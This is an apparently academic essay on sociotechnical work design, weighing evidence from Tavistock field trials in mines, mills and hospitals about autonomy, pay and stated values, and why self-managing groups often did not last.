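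### What else changed in each trial

*Our Evolving Heritage of STS Perspectives* reports that Emery and Einar Thorsrud ran their Norwegian field experiments in the paper, metal and chemical industries. At Hunsfos, as at Ahmedabad and Rushton, the operators gained other things besides control over their work, and the researchers had no comparison group. Sheppard's pits in the East Midlands also changed their mining method when they adopted autonomous groups.

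| Trial | Main change in work | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| East Midlands pits | One group did every operation | Mining method, and the same day wage for all |
| Ahmedabad, automatic looms | Groups shared several jobs | Grades, bonuses, shifts and permanent passes |
| Ahmedabad, non-automatic looms | Groups shared several jobs | Pay, shifts and a device on the looms |
| Hunsfos pulp department | Operators took on all the department's tasks | Training, quality bonus and the timber |
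| Rushton mine | One section regulated itself | Top rate of pay for its members |

The East Midlands case is the most useful for separating autonomy from pay. The men received a flat day wage, which their managers thought suited continuous mining better than a bonus. Trist reports that productivity and satisfaction were unusually and consistently high. If so, groups can do well without a bonus. The men still had no reason to leave extra work for one another, because nobody could earn more that way.

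Separate pay later damaged the same groups. The union negotiated special rates for men who operated the new equipment, and bonuses followed for other classes of worker. Trist says this broke up the groups, and within a year or two the pits had returned to conventional working. Management had also turned against autonomous groups, so pay was not the only cause. Still, the sequence is more consistent with the evidence from Durham and the warping department than with a theory that only authority matters. Members of a group are unlikely to keep regulating a whole task together if the employer pays them to care about different parts of it.

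The people who adopted composite working in the mines may have thought of it mainly as a pay arrangement. Hugh Murray searched the archives of the British coalfields and found quite a few composite agreements from the mid-1950s, which managers and unions had regarded only as wage settlements. Trist takes this as a failure to see what the agreements implied for the organisation of work. It is also a reason to be careful about saying which part of the agreement produced the results.

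Some attempts didn't get far enough to produce a result. Murray and his colleagues had little success introducing multiskilling in the mines that posted specialists through a "pit market". At a large teaching hospital, Tavistock researchers proposed making a group of nurses responsible for a group of patients on an experimental ward, but doctors and administrators resisted. We can't tell from such failures how well the groups would have performed, but they suggest that the trials with results came disproportionately from workplaces where managers, unions and workers were willing to cooperate. A company that imposes the same design on an unwilling workforce shouldn't expect the same effect.

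Later writers differ about this record. Pasmore, Winby and colleagues (2018), in *Reflections*, refer to "compelling evidence of the effectiveness of the approach", and say it failed to spread because leaders feared losing control. Mumford is also sympathetic, and says that researchers always monitored the results closely, but she concludes that few of the attempts had any long-term success. These views differ partly because a trial can work and still not last. But the evidence from Ahmedabad and Rushton is not compelling on productivity. It supports a more modest conclusion, that groups in several industries could run interdependent work without close supervision, at least for some time, and that many of their members preferred it.

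### When does local discretion pay?

Pasmore and colleagues say workers' knowledge improves performance by helping to deal with technological uncertainty and variation. If so, giving workers control should improve performance much more where the work often departs from the plan than where it rarely does.

Rice's plan for the loom sheds allowed for four stoppages an hour on each loom, with a group of eight people looking after twelve looms. Such a group has 48 stoppages an hour, or one every 75 seconds, so a supervisor could not decide what to do about each one.

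A loom running at 80% efficiency is idle for twelve minutes an hour. If four stoppages account for all of that time, each lasts three minutes on average. A group that restarts the loom one minute sooner each time saves four minutes an hour and raises efficiency to about 87%. If the loom stopped only once an hour, restarting it one minute sooner would add less than two percentage points, which might not repay the cost of training everyone.

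If a machine stops *n* times an hour and local control saves *m* minutes per stop, the machine gains *nm* minutes of running time an hour. The gain is negative if workers take longer to make the repair than a specialist would take to arrive and make it. Local control therefore saves the most time when stoppages are frequent, the specialist is far away, and workers can learn to make the repair well.

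Discretion matters when the kind of problem varies, as with a dangerous roof in a mine or an unusual load of timber at a pulp mill. Warp threads break often and unpredictably, but the repair is much the same each time, so by Ashby's law one standard response is enough. Writers who say that autonomy is useful under uncertainty often have both situations in mind.

The two meanings lead to different predictions for Ahmedabad. People had to intervene more often on non-automatic looms, but much of this was the routine job of changing a bobbin within about twenty seconds. Automatic looms did the routine work and left people more of the exceptions. The groups should therefore have done better in the non-automatic sheds if what mattered was the frequency of interventions, and in the automatic sheds if it was their variety. The groups lasted in the automatic sheds, but this is only weak support for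 the second meaning, because Trist also reports that training lapsed in the non-automatic sheds and that new middle managers knew little about the original change.

Around 1960 Tavistock researchers studied chemical plants and power stations, where variety matters even more. Workers there watched the process, interpreted what they saw and made adjustments, usually with others, to keep it steady. They no longer shaped the material by hand. At about the same time, Joan Woodward noticed that such plants had fewer supervisors than mass-production factories. This fits the idea that workers in these plants have to regulate the process themselves. But neither she nor the Tavistock researchers compared plants that gave operators discretion with similar plants that withheld it, so their findings don't show whether discretion improved performance.

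Size could instead explain some of the differences. Trist mentions a chain of small shops, each with four to six employees who shared the tasks and had all-round skills. When the company enlarged its shops and sold more kinds of goods, specialised jobs and formal controls appeared. A wider range of goods presumably made the work more varied, so the employees might have benefited from more discretion, but they got less. The company may have found sharing impractical with more staff, or it may just have followed the usual way of running a large shop. The composite longwall, with 41 men, shows that sharing can work in a much larger group.

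On a car assembly line, by contrast, each worker does nearly the same task every time. Mumford notes that Volvo and other Swedish manufacturers tried in the 1980s to replace the line with group work that was not paced by a machine, though some car plants still use the line. There is a good case for either arrangement. With a standard method, one worker's improvement can quickly spread to everyone who does the same job, as long as managers let workers help revise the method. A group that builds a large part of the car can see how an early mistake causes trouble later, and its members do not have to wait for the slowest station on a line.

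Hours per car alone cannot decide between two ways of organising work. Suppose one plant takes 20 hours to build a car and another takes 25, but the second plant's model has more parts to fit and needs four more hours under any method. The organisation of work can then account for at most one of the five hours, and differences in automation or in what suppliers deliver ready-made might account for that one too. Properly adjusted figures could show which plant uses less labour, but they would leave out absence, injuries, the cost of replacing people who leave, and whether the workers would choose the same arrangement if the two took equally long.

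## Do stated values change what people can do at work?

To learn whether work design matters more than stated values, researchers need workplaces that changed one but not the other. The field trials are little help because managers who give a group control of its work also signal that they trust it. Trist therefore relies heavily on cases in which an employer or a government tried to improve industrial life without changing the jobs.

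### Better policies, same jobs

His main example is Glacier Metal, which consulted its workers and also had a formal appeals procedure. *Appeals procedure at the Glacier Metal Company* treats the right to appeal against someone in authority as a cornerstone of social democracy that people arguing about industrial democracy had neglected because they focused on ownership and top-level policy.

A right of appeal protects a worker after a manager has made a decision, and it may make managers more careful beforehand. But the right to appeal against a reprimand does not let a returns clerk open the till. Trist likewise thought the split at Glacier persisted because the jobs had not changed.

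This is plausible, but the Glacier study cannot confirm it. Trist described Jaques as approaching the firm purely as a social system, and nobody redesigned the jobs to see whether the split would close. Consultation and appeals also gave workers formal rights, which go beyond statements of values. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about an employer who just announces good values, though it would be odd if an announcement achieved what formal rights had not.

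### Workers on the board

Norwegian law gave workers seats on the boards of state-owned companies and of companies in which the state held some capital. When the employers' and union confederations asked for research into industrial democracy in the 1960s, the Norwegian and Tavistock researchers began with these worker directors. They interviewed board members, including the worker directors, as well as leading managers and union officials. Emery, Thorsrud and Trist (1969), in *Form and content in industrial democracy*, first published their account in Norwegian in 1964. (Mumford describes the creation of worker directors as part of the research programme, whereas in Trist's account the seats already existed.)

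People valued the directors as a form of democratic control, but the researchers found that even capable directors had no effect on performance or on alienation on the shop floor. This is because putting workers on the board leaves most jobs unchanged. If two of a smelter's 600 workers become directors, they can vote on a new furnace, but the other 598 still have the same tasks, foreman and rules.

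"No effect" may still be too strong a conclusion, because Trist mentions neither a survey of the shop floor nor a comparison with companies that had no worker directors. The finding suggests that authority in one part of an organisation does not automatically extend to another. It doesn't compare the effects of design and values, since a board seat is itself part of an organisation's structure.

Trist later made this point by separating collective bargaining, representation on boards and councils, ownership, and what he called "work-linked" democracy, in which people take part in decisions about their own work. In 1980 he gave Yugoslavia the top score of four for both representation and ownership, but barely above zero for work-linked democracy. The scores are his own estimates, but the combination makes sense because workers can own a factory and elect its council while still tending a machine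 exactly as an engineer has prescribed.

Emery's argument that suitable structures must come before good social relations needs a qualification, because Glacier and the Norwegian boards both had new structures. If the argument is right, it has to be about the structure of the job itself.

### Shell's statement of philosophy

Shell's British company began with a statement of values. According to *Company Development Programme based on New Management Philosophy* (1971), the company was troubled by poor motivation and low productivity, and a small planning team in its personnel department proposed new objectives and a new management philosophy. Mumford adds that managers wanted to automate the refineries further and thought they would first need a fully committed workforce. Part of the philosophy was that a company's resources also belong to society.

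Shell and the Tavistock then held two-and-a-half-day residential conferences at which people discussed and amended the draft before ratifying it. Everyone from the board to the shop floor of five refineries took part, along with shop stewards and outside union officials. Trist concluded that neither managers nor workers would commit to redesign unless it had values and principles that everyone could see.

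That conclusion is awkward for a founder of a theory that puts structure first, but designers need operators' knowledge to trace variances, and a refinery operator who suspects that management is planning redundancies will keep what he knows about the plant to himself. Mumford reports that workers in Norway generally believed any change management proposed must be for the worse.

However, ratifying a commitment to redesign jobs did not in itself change them, for example by giving an operator control of a valve. Shop stewards at the conferences could also change the text, unlike with an ordinary mission statement, so people may have responded more to the chance to negotiate than to the philosophy. The programme stalled after about four years amid difficulties in the company and the industry. Blackler and Brown (1980) later re-examined the programme for lessons in *Whatever happened to Shell's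 new philosophy of management?*

### The nurses' task lists

A Tavistock study of a general teaching hospital provides some of the best evidence for both sides. The matron had asked for help with allocating student nurses to practical work. *Nurses Under Stress* (Menzies Lyth, 1961) reports that nurses felt worried and guilty, rates of minor sickness were high, and many students gave up their training.

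On a typical ward, eight to ten students, a sister and a staff nurse looked after about thirty patients. The students worked from lists that fixed the order, timing and method of their tasks, so each student did a few things for many patients. Suppose ten students do five tasks a day for each of thirty patients. That makes 150 tasks, or fifteen per student. If two students share each type of task, each student sees fifteen patients once a day, and each patient sees five students. If the sister instead assigns each student three patients, the student still does fifteen tasks a day but sees each patient five times.

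The hospital's teachers stressed close contact with patients, and senior nurses campaigned against calling patients by their bed numbers. The students wanted close contact too, but according to Menzies Lyth, the organisation of the work prevented it. A student could not even reorder her tasks when the ward became busy, or leave out a less necessary one. This case supports the weak reading of the theory's central claim better than Glacier does, because the nurses could not act on the value even though it was sincerely and widely held.

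Menzies Lyth, however, gives feelings and customs a larger part in explaining the design than Emery did. She argues that the hospital's organisation had developed, without anyone planning it, to protect nurses from anxiety. A nurse who hardly knows a patient suffers less when he dies. Detailed instructions spare her from making decisions, and repeated checks mean no one person has to bear the blame. Menzies Lyth calls such arrangements social defences.

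There are more ordinary explanations for the hospital's narrow jobs. A hospital that relies on trainees who keep moving between wards needs tasks that any second-year student can do. Menzies Lyth noticed that wards had enough staff for their busiest times and that students were sometimes idle, which counts against a simple wish to save labour. But Trist remarks that the jobs closely resembled those in large-scale industry, where workers did not have to defend themselves against the distress of caring for dying patients.

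The resistance of doctors and administrators to the Tavistock's plan for group nursing on an experimental ward is harder to interpret, because Kraemer connects it with professional culture but doesn't say what they objected to. They also had the authority to refuse, whereas student nurses with the same doubts could not have stopped the plan. *Work from the 1950s that can help us reform healthcare today* (Smith, 2014) quotes Menzies Lyth's observation that "changes tended to be initiated only at the point of crisis." Yet by 1961 the hospital had given students longer stays on each ward and introduced training that carried more real responsibility, so its culture was an obstacle but did not prevent all change. Kraemer says that academics celebrated the idea of social defences but few workplaces applied it.

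When the study led to new responsibilities, Menzies Lyth saw nurses pass them up the hierarchy, which is a problem for the strong reading that design determines what people will do. She thinks that students who hardly ever make decisions never learn to trust their own. Some of the better students also left, which must have affected who was there to take on responsibility later. Work design can therefore shape people's willingness to use discretion, but this takes years, and the effects of an old design can persist after it has been changed.

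### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

In *Theory in Practice* (1974), the American organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön offered a way to describe the gap between what the nurses learned and what they did. They called the principles people give when asked to explain their conduct their *espoused theory*. The principles that guide the conduct are their *theory-in-use*, which an observer has to work out by watching them. A supervisor may say that she trusts her clerks' judgement but overturn every refund above twenty pounds. Her theory-in-use is consistent, but it differs from her espoused theory.

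Argyris and Schön thought people are often unaware of the difference. The hospital's senior nurses were at least partly aware of it. They told the researchers they sympathised with students who had made mistakes, but they reprimanded them on duty because they had learned no other way of dealing with juniors.

Evidence that stated values don't change what people can do at work does not show that the values people act on have no effect. The clerks in the example have authority on paper, but their supervisor takes it away by habitually overturning their refunds. A sociotechnical theorist could fairly reply that her power to do so is part of the design. But another supervisor with the same power might never use it, and her clerks could do more.

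A theory-in-use can also be a circular explanation. If a researcher infers the supervisor's rule from the refunds she overturns, he can't cite the rule as the reason she overturned them. He has to use it to predict something new, such as how she will handle expensive exchanges.

### Workers who change their own jobs

Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton introduced the term *job crafting* in 2001 for the changes workers make to their own jobs without a manager redesigning them. Workers may add or drop tasks, change whom they deal with, or think of the job differently. In one of their examples, some hospital cleaners saw their work as cleaning and did what the job required. Others with the same job saw themselves as helping patients recover, and they talked to patients and visitors and fitted their cleaning around the nurses' work.

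This is consistent with the weak reading, even though the cleaners did things that nobody had designed into the job, because nothing in the job stopped them. They had time between rooms, and nobody was timing their conversations. A cutterman on a conventional longwall could not have taken up filling coal in the same way. Crafting takes place in the discretionary part of a job, which is often larger than managers know, as it was among the Ahmedabad weavers who minded one another's looms.

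The cleaners are a more serious problem for the strong reading because they behaved differently despite having the same employer and prescribed tasks.

### Culture as a cause of design

The case for organisational culture rests on shared assumptions rather than mission statements. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), the American psychologist Edgar Schein distinguished an organisation's basic assumptions from its visible arrangements and espoused values. A group acquires these assumptions while solving its problems. If a solution keeps working, members stop thinking of it as a choice and teach it to newcomers as the way things are.

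On Schein's view, work design is largely a product of culture. Managers who assume that clerks steal will lock the till, and if a consultant persuades them to unlock it, they will soon find another way to check on the clerks. This is compatible with the weak reading, since the locked till does stop the clerk. Schein and Emery would differ over where to start, because Schein thinks a redesign that leaves the assumptions alone is likely to revert to the old design.

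*A causal model of organizational performance and change* makes the bolder claim that culture and beliefs can lead organisations to do "fundamentally unsound things from a business point of view". Such cases would be good evidence that culture and beliefs affect work design, because managers' financial calculations cannot easily explain a design that loses money.

Trist describes a possible case. The British steel company Richard Thomas and Baldwin was about to build a steelworks, intended to be the most modern in Europe, and wanted to break with the industry's old working practices. Its director of education and training asked the Tavistock to help devise new roles through workshops with managers, foremen, operators and shop stewards. But the site proved marshier than expected, construction fell behind, costs rose, and the workshops never took place. The company hurriedly put together an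 organisation and brought back all the old roles and practices, with what Trist calls severe consequences.

The managers may have fallen back on what they took for granted, as Schein would expect. But the old roles would also have come with familiar job titles, pay rates and union agreements, while someone would have had to negotiate these for the new roles. A rushed manager with no attachment to the old culture might therefore have chosen the old roles too.

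The Haighmoor miners' revived practices are a better example of culture at work. Trist and his colleagues subtitled their 1963 book "The Loss, Rediscovery and Transformation of a Work Tradition". The miners could do little with that tradition while the longwall cycle kept them apart, but it survived, and they already knew how a self-managing group worked when the shorter faces arrived.

The Tavistock researchers treated culture as a condition of success in Norway. From the country's history, they expected direct participation to do well there because it had strong egalitarian traditions and deference to authority had never become entrenched. Three of the four main experiments lasted for some time, but without similar experiments in a more deferential country to compare them with, the expectation remains a reasonable guess.

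### Technology as a cause

A technological determinist would say that both sides are arguing about effects of technology, because machinery settles how people must organise their work and their values adapt to it. In the 1950s and 1960s, several British researchers found connections between technology and organisation. Joan Woodward related types of production to management structure, and Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker found a looser, less mechanical style of management in more technologically advanced firms. Trist says that many readers, though not necessarily the researchers, took such studies to mean that technology left no organisational choice.

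After the Haighmoor study, the Coal Board's divisional managers told Trist and Bamforth that autonomous groups might succeed on shortwalls but would not be feasible on longwalls. The Tavistock replied with a comparison of two longwall faces in Durham that had much the same technology but very different organisations. Autonomous groups proved feasible on one of them, the composite longwall.

The Durham exception refutes the claim that a technology permits only one form of organisation, but not the weaker claim that technology makes some forms much more common. It is therefore consistent with Woodward's averages.

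Trist objected more generally that a society's technology and culture produce each other, so its choice of technology already expresses how it sees the world. If so, values may have their greatest influence before anyone designs a job, when a company decides which machines to develop or buy. Belief in determinism can then be partly self-fulfilling, because engineers who think the machinery requires a certain way of organising work will not look for another, and their companies will seem to confirm the theory.

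### Crossing values with designs

To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to vary values and work design independently. In the hospital, some wards could keep the task lists, and others could give each nurse her own patients. Within each group, half the wards would hear a new and sustained message from senior nurses about knowing patients as individuals. The invented figures below give the share of shifts on which a nurse changes the order of her work to suit a patient.

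| | No new message | New message |
|---|---|---|
| Task lists | 2% | 3% |
| Own patients | 25% | 50% |

With these results, the message adds one percentage point where nurses follow lists and 25 points where they have their own patients. The redesign adds 23 points without the message and 47 with it. The effect of each depends on the other, so it would make no sense to ask whether design or values matters more in general. On the strong reading, the two figures in the bottom row should be nearly equal. If stated values could replace a redesign, the top row should show a large increase.

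Researchers have only parts of this comparison. The Durham coalfield comes close to the same values under different designs, since Trist says that miners there had uniform customs and shared traditions. The miners behaved very differently on the two faces, but the composite men had chosen their own workmates, so their attitudes may have differed too. The hospital cleaners had different values under the same design. They had enough freedom for their attitudes to matter, and nobody tested whether the differences would disappear by giving half of them a stricter job.

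The weak reading fits these cases, since none shows an announcement alone giving anyone a power that the work design did not allow. Values changed what people could do when someone with authority used them to change the design, or when the law changed it. A Norwegian act of 1976, for example, backs a statement of values with some authority by giving workers the right to demand jobs that meet Emery's six requirements. But the reading has to refer to the design people actually work under, which may allow more discretion than the one on paper, as it did for the cleaners. This makes the reading too easy to defend, since one can call any surprising behaviour a sign of hidden discretion. For a fair test, researchers would record beforehand which tasks a nurse can postpone and whose permission she needs.

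The strong reading does not hold as a general rule, because the cleaners behaved differently in the same job and the nurses handed back responsibility they had just received. The more modest claim that design makes some conduct much more likely, especially when pay rewards it, is still credible.

The ward experiment would also need to distinguish what the hospital says from what its nurses believe. Since managers cannot assign beliefs at random, as they can a message, the nearest substitute would be to take nurses from two training schools with different traditions and randomly divide each school's nurses between the two kinds of ward. The nurses would have to stay on their assigned wards for months, because a nurse who moved every few weeks would carry the habits of one ward into the next.

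## Why did self-managing groups often fail to last, and whose interests did they serve?

Many of the self-managing groups in the founding studies ended, or never spread beyond one site, although nobody had shown that they worked badly. Managers stopped some and neglected others, and in Pennsylvania the opposition came from fellow miners. Most of the record comes from Trist, who had helped to run several of the projects, so it is more reliable on what his opponents did than on why they did it.

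### The Coal Board's objections

The National Coal Board's divisional managers stopped Trist and Bamforth from continuing their research at the Haighmoor seam and objected to any mention of the seam in the two men's 1951 paper. The managers said publicity would raise hopes they could not fulfil, because they thought autonomous groups would not work on longwalls. Trist believed the managers feared losing power to the groups while they were tightening managerial control to mechanise the mines faster.

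Both motives may have been real, but Trist's explanation is more plausible because a manager who sincerely believes that a method cannot spread has little reason to stop research that could prove him right. Still, Trist was guessing at the motives of people who had just shut him out.

Sheppard's autonomous groups in the East Midlands got further and had begun to spread to six pits. Each pit sent eight operators, foremen and mechanics to a training school for a week, and the trainees then met weekly to compare experiences. According to Trist, a new divisional chairman took over, and management judged the whole scheme by Sheppard's cutter-loader, a machine that cut and loaded coal in one operation. Managers preferred a similar machine for further mechanisation, so they dropped the scheme. They also stopped the research, although the money for it came from elsewhere. Trist does not mention any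 attempt to find out whether the groups could have used the other machine.

The researchers had much better evidence in Durham, but it made no difference. Trist and Hugh Murray sent the Board a report in 1958, and nobody disputed the results. But oil was replacing coal, and the Board was closing uneconomic pits in the older coalfields. It also needed the union's support for the National Power Loading Agreement, which covered pay on mechanised faces. It did not want to encourage anything new that might disrupt the closures or the agreement. The Durham Miners' Association forwarded the report to the union's national executive, and the Tavistock never received a reply.

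According to Mumford, one reason for the union's coolness was that group working conflicted with wage negotiations based on the traditional division of jobs. Yet the union had supported the men's proposals at the Haighmoor, and its Durham region had welcomed the research. Group working could evidently suit a union at the pit while causing trouble for it in national bargaining.

### Ahmedabad, Norway and Rushton

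At Ahmedabad, the groups in the automatic loom sheds lasted, while the non-automatic sheds gradually returned to conventional working. Mumford instead reports that when Rice visited in 1963, the old methods had returned because a new management was reluctant to give up power. But she cites a paper Rice published in 1953, ten years before the visit, and Eric Miller found the automatic sheds still working in groups in 1970. Her account may be true only of the non-automatic sheds.

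Trist blames the relapse on neglect, citing the lapse in training, the arrival of new middle managers, and senior managers' preoccupation with marketing and diversification. This doesn't explain why group working survived in the automatic sheds under the same senior managers. The non-automatic sheds may have relapsed because they could go back to a familiar system that had hardly changed since the mill opened seventy-five years earlier. The automatic looms had disrupted the old jobs before Rice arrived. If managers stop maintaining a group scheme, it may last longer where they would have to invent a new system to replace it.

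The other mills in the city never adopted the method. When Trist asked the textile union's leader about this in 1976, he said the other owners did not want to share the power.

In Norway, three of the four main experiments lasted. The researchers had expected prominent sites to persuade other companies, but the sites became "encapsulated", as Trist puts it, and had little influence on the rest of industry. Mumford reports that engineers and technologists saw some of the changes as a threat to their position and status. The approach spread in Sweden, where a better-educated generation was staying away from the dullest jobs or leaving them. The prospect of solving this problem through group working probably did more to persuade Swedish employers than the Norwegian results could have done alone.

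At the Rushton mine, encapsulation was a condition of support. Both the mine and the sponsors of the national programme insisted on an experimental design, with an autonomous section set apart from the others. This separation caused the resentment over top-rate pay that split the union. Bad luck made matters worse, because experienced men withdrew from the second section to stay with a foreman, who then deserted them. The attempt to extend the scheme to the whole mine failed. A separate section is useful for measuring an effect, but at Rushton it also gave most of the workforce a reason to oppose the scheme.

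### Why managers ended arrangements that worked

Managers' fear of losing power fits the Haighmoor case and the reply about the mill owners. It also fits the Standard Motor Company, where management later fiercely opposed the self-managing gangs under which the company had prospered. Trist adds a psychoanalytic explanation from Melanie Klein. He suggests that people who cannot bear somebody else having a good thing may come to see it as bad and then attack it and its creators. This is very hard to test, and the cases can be explained without it. One of the three overmen on the composite face in Durham lost his job because the group succeeded, so a supervisor could oppose such a change without envy.

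Fear of losing power explains less of the opposition at Rushton, which came from other miners and was about pay. Pay also helped break up the East Midlands groups, after the union negotiated special rates for some of their members. In both cases, workers gained individually from an agreement that made it harder for a group to form or stay together.

A self-managing group can end when the managers who support it change jobs, even if nobody is very hostile to it. Suppose a group needs the consent of a pit manager, an area manager and a divisional chairman, that each post changes hands once in five years, and that each newcomer is as likely to keep the group as to end it. The chance that the group survives all three changes is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The real odds are unknown, but the example shows why a group that depends on personal support is fragile even if its opponents don't outnumber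 its supporters.

### Technology that made work visible from above

In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray (2002) examine the balance of power between miners and managers in British mines. They argue that group working gave miners a great deal of control over their work and made them strongly committed to the group. In their view, this separates it from the "teamwork" that later writers associated with Japanese companies. The tasks may look similar, but the two differ in who has the power to define the relationship between employer and worker.

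They also think that the miners' autonomy lasted much longer than Trist suggests in his account of blocked projects. He followed a formal arrangement, the composite agreement, whereas they include the control that ordinary face groups had acquired by custom and bargaining. Groups took on new members themselves, and bargained with the deputy or overman for extra payments when machines broke down. This autonomy survived several new technologies and changes in the payment system. One of those changes was the National Power Loading Agreement, under which management gave deputies more responsibility for production and for deploying men, reversing the move towards boundary management in Durham.

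Miners lost their autonomy permanently only when the Board combined full automation with surveillance. By the late 1970s it was developing MINOS, a computer system for controlling collieries, which included FIDO (Face Information Digested On-line) to collect information from the coalface. Until then, a manager on the surface had depended largely on the men and their deputies to learn why a face had stopped. A group could rest, rearrange its tasks or deal with a bad roof in its own way, and then explain the delay in its own terms. Once managers could see the stoppages, they could question each one.

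The miners had held part of their discretion only because managers lacked information. Nobody had formally granted that discretion, so it could end without a formal decision. Its loss also depended on how the Board used the technology, since the Board could have sent the figures to the face groups first, as Cherns's principle on information requires. The effect of surveillance is hard to isolate because the union lost the 1984–85 strike and many pits closed during the same period, so miners would have had less power to resist close supervision in any case.

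### Did redesign return control to workers?

Labour process theory is a Marxist approach to studying how employers get work out of the people they hire and keep control over that work. In its best-known text, *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American writer and former metalworker Harry Braverman rejected the common belief that workforces were becoming more skilled. According to *Defending Marx and Braverman*, he argued that employers use scientific advances to separate the planning of work from its execution, which deskills workers and gives management more control. He regarded corporate job-enrichment schemes as a style of management that let workers make minor choices.

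Braverman and the Tavistock researchers had more in common than this suggests. *Labour and Monopoly Capital*, Coombs's review of Braverman's book, reports that he also criticised socialists who would keep the capitalist factory much as it was and add a formal structure of "workers' control". Trist made nearly the same point when he gave Yugoslavia top marks for ownership but almost none for work-linked democracy.

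A sociotechnical theorist can reply that the composite miners did regain some of the planning, since they decided who would do which task and how to recover from a delay. They also needed more skills than the men on the conventional face. Miners had proposed the staffing at the Haighmoor, so managers did not simply invent group working to pacify them.

The reply holds for the organisation of a shift but not for larger decisions. In Durham, management could still order a deeper cut. *Barriers to the development of self‐organizing teams*, which used questionnaires and observation to study three teams, found a high level of self-organisation in routine work. Management had not delegated communication tasks, though there was a great need to do so. The teams were officially responsible for shift tasks, but in practice only the group coordinator did them. Braverman's criticism is therefore a sound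 warning that managers usually hand over little planning, but Durham is evidence against the claim that redesign never returns any to workers.

### Who received the gains?

In *Job redesign*, Kelly (1979) tested sociotechnical theory and two other theories of job redesign against published cases and his own new material. He concluded that for most employees, performance improved because of changes in pay, control, staffing and working methods, not because the work itself had become more satisfying. He also argued that redesign does not serve employers and workers equally, because it brings workers harder work and job losses.

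A researcher can easily overlook these costs by interviewing only the workers who remain. The following figures are invented.

| | Before redesign | After redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 40 | 34 |
| Weekly pay per worker | £100 | £115 |
| Total weekly wages | £4,000 | £3,910 |
| Weekly output | 1,000 units | 1,100 units |
| Wages per unit | £4.00 | £3.55 |

All 34 remaining workers are better paid, but each produces about 29% more for 15% more pay, so the company pays 11% less in wages for each unit. The original forty together receive £90 a week less than before. Whether this serves the workers depends on what happens to the other six and how much harder the 34 have to work.

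Kelly's account fits Ahmedabad well, since the second trial there brought large pay rises and removed 33 workers. It fits Durham less well, because the composite team was slightly larger than the conventional one, so its higher output did not come from removing men at the face, though the shared pay note may explain much of it. The two composite panels shared a pay agreement, but the one with more rotation seems to have protected its men better from strain, which pay cannot explain. Trist adds that only one man left the composite faces in two years.

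Kelly acknowledged methodological and conceptual shortcomings in his theory. His argument about what raised output is still stronger than the usual sociotechnical one, because so many of the trials changed pay or staffing along with the work. It is less convincing if it is taken to mean that workers gained nothing else.

The reversals are also hard to explain if employers supported group working only because it raised output. The Coal Board did not dispute the higher output in Durham, yet it declined to act on it. Managers may value control for its own sake or because they expect to need it later, which is closer to Braverman's view than to an explanation based on productivity alone.

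### Autonomy as a management strategy

Trist and Bamforth used "responsible autonomy" for a group's regulation of its own work. Andrew Friedman, a British economist, used the same phrase in 1977 for a management strategy. Managers who follow it give workers some leeway and try to win their loyalty, so that workers will use the leeway for the firm's benefit. Under the opposite strategy, "direct control", managers supervise closely and leave workers as little responsibility as possible. In *Managerial Strategies, Activities, Techniques and Technology*, Friedman restates his central proposition that changes in markets and worker resistance push managers to change strategy in predictable ways.

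The history of the 1970s supports him. Mumford says most initiatives came from company leaders who wanted stability and, above all, relief from labour shortages. She expected fewer initiatives once unemployment was high. In Italy, where the unions had led the demand for change, Fiat and Olivetti agreed to experiments in the early 1970s. After the economic crisis of 1974, managements returned to the Taylorist model to try to break the unions.

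The Haighmoor decision fits Friedman's theory poorly, though. Around 1950 Britain badly needed coal and miners were leaving for factories, so managers had good reason to offer autonomy. Instead they relied on mechanisation and tighter control. Managers evidently have some choice under Friedman's two pressures, and their beliefs about machinery affect what they choose.

Friedman's point is that an employer who gave workers discretion to keep them from leaving may take it back when they have nowhere else to go. A sociotechnical theorist could fairly reply that the employer's motive does not matter much to a miner's present position if the miner can take turns at the worst job and has a say in how to recover from a delay. But the motive may still affect whether the miner keeps that discretion.

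### Team members who police one another

The American researcher James Barker studied a small electronics manufacturer that had replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. His book *The Discipline of Teamwork* (1999) treats such teams as a means of social control. Members at first agreed on general values, such as getting orders out on time. As new people joined, the established members turned these values into rules about matters like attendance, and confronted anyone who broke them. Barker called this "concertive control" and thought it stricter than the supervision it replaced. Teammates are there all day, so a worker can't relax as she could when a supervisor left the room.

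The teams Barker studied were arguably not autonomous groups in the Tavistock's sense. Cooney (2004), in *Empowered self‐management and the design of work teams*, argues that "empowered" teams get larger tasks and greater accountability, but management still directs the system of control, and team members regulate themselves according to norms that serve it. On this view, Barker observed the effects of making teams responsible for results while managers still decided which results mattered.

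The reply only partly succeeds, because the sociotechnical approach to pay gives workers a reason to police one another even in a highly autonomous group. If 41 men share a bonus equally and one man's carelessness costs the group £41, he loses £1 and the others lose £40 between them, while a supervisor on a fixed salary would lose nothing. The miners' groups could also treat men they did not want harshly. Men without a place in a group were "on the market" and received only a minimum rate, which carried the stigma of not being worth a place.

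Pressure from workmates can also be useful, especially in a mine, where one man's carelessness can endanger the others. Barker studied only one company, so his case cannot show that teams are usually stricter than supervisors, but it does show that a group's autonomy is different from a member's. Designers who give authority to a group should therefore also specify what the group may demand of a member and to whom the member can appeal.

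### Who may change the design

Sociotechnical designers have concentrated on who should make decisions about the work, and have paid much less attention to who can later reassign those decisions. In most of the trials, management kept that power. If a store manager lets clerks settle refunds of up to £50 but can restore the old limit without asking anyone, the clerks have that discretion only as long as she approves of how they use it. Cautious clerks may then refuse refunds they think are fair in case she objects, and so lose some of their discretion even if she never restores the old limit.

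The design should therefore specify who can change it, for what reasons and after what notice. The store could agree with its clerks that the £50 limit will stay for a year unless losses from mistaken refunds exceed a stated amount. They could also agree to examine the figures together before any change. Under Sweden's law on the joint regulation of working life, which took effect in 1977, unions did not have to rely on management's goodwill. Mumford reports that they could apply pressure if managers made too little progress.

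Such protection also makes a bad design harder to correct. If thieves discover that the store pays refunds of £49 without checking the receipt, the manager cannot wait a year. She could be allowed to suspend the limit for a week, after which it would return automatically unless the clerks' representatives agreed to a change.

A written agreement also protects workers only as far as they can enforce it. The miners had bargaining power while the country needed their coal and managers could not see the face, and they lost much of their autonomy when neither was true. A clerk whom the store can easily replace may not dare to invoke even an excellent agreement.

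## What happens to discretion when decisions are automated?

When an organisation automates a decision, the worker who used to make it loses discretion over it. But somebody still has to choose the rule the software applies and deal with the cases it can't handle, so some of the discretion moves to other people or to a different part of the worker's job.

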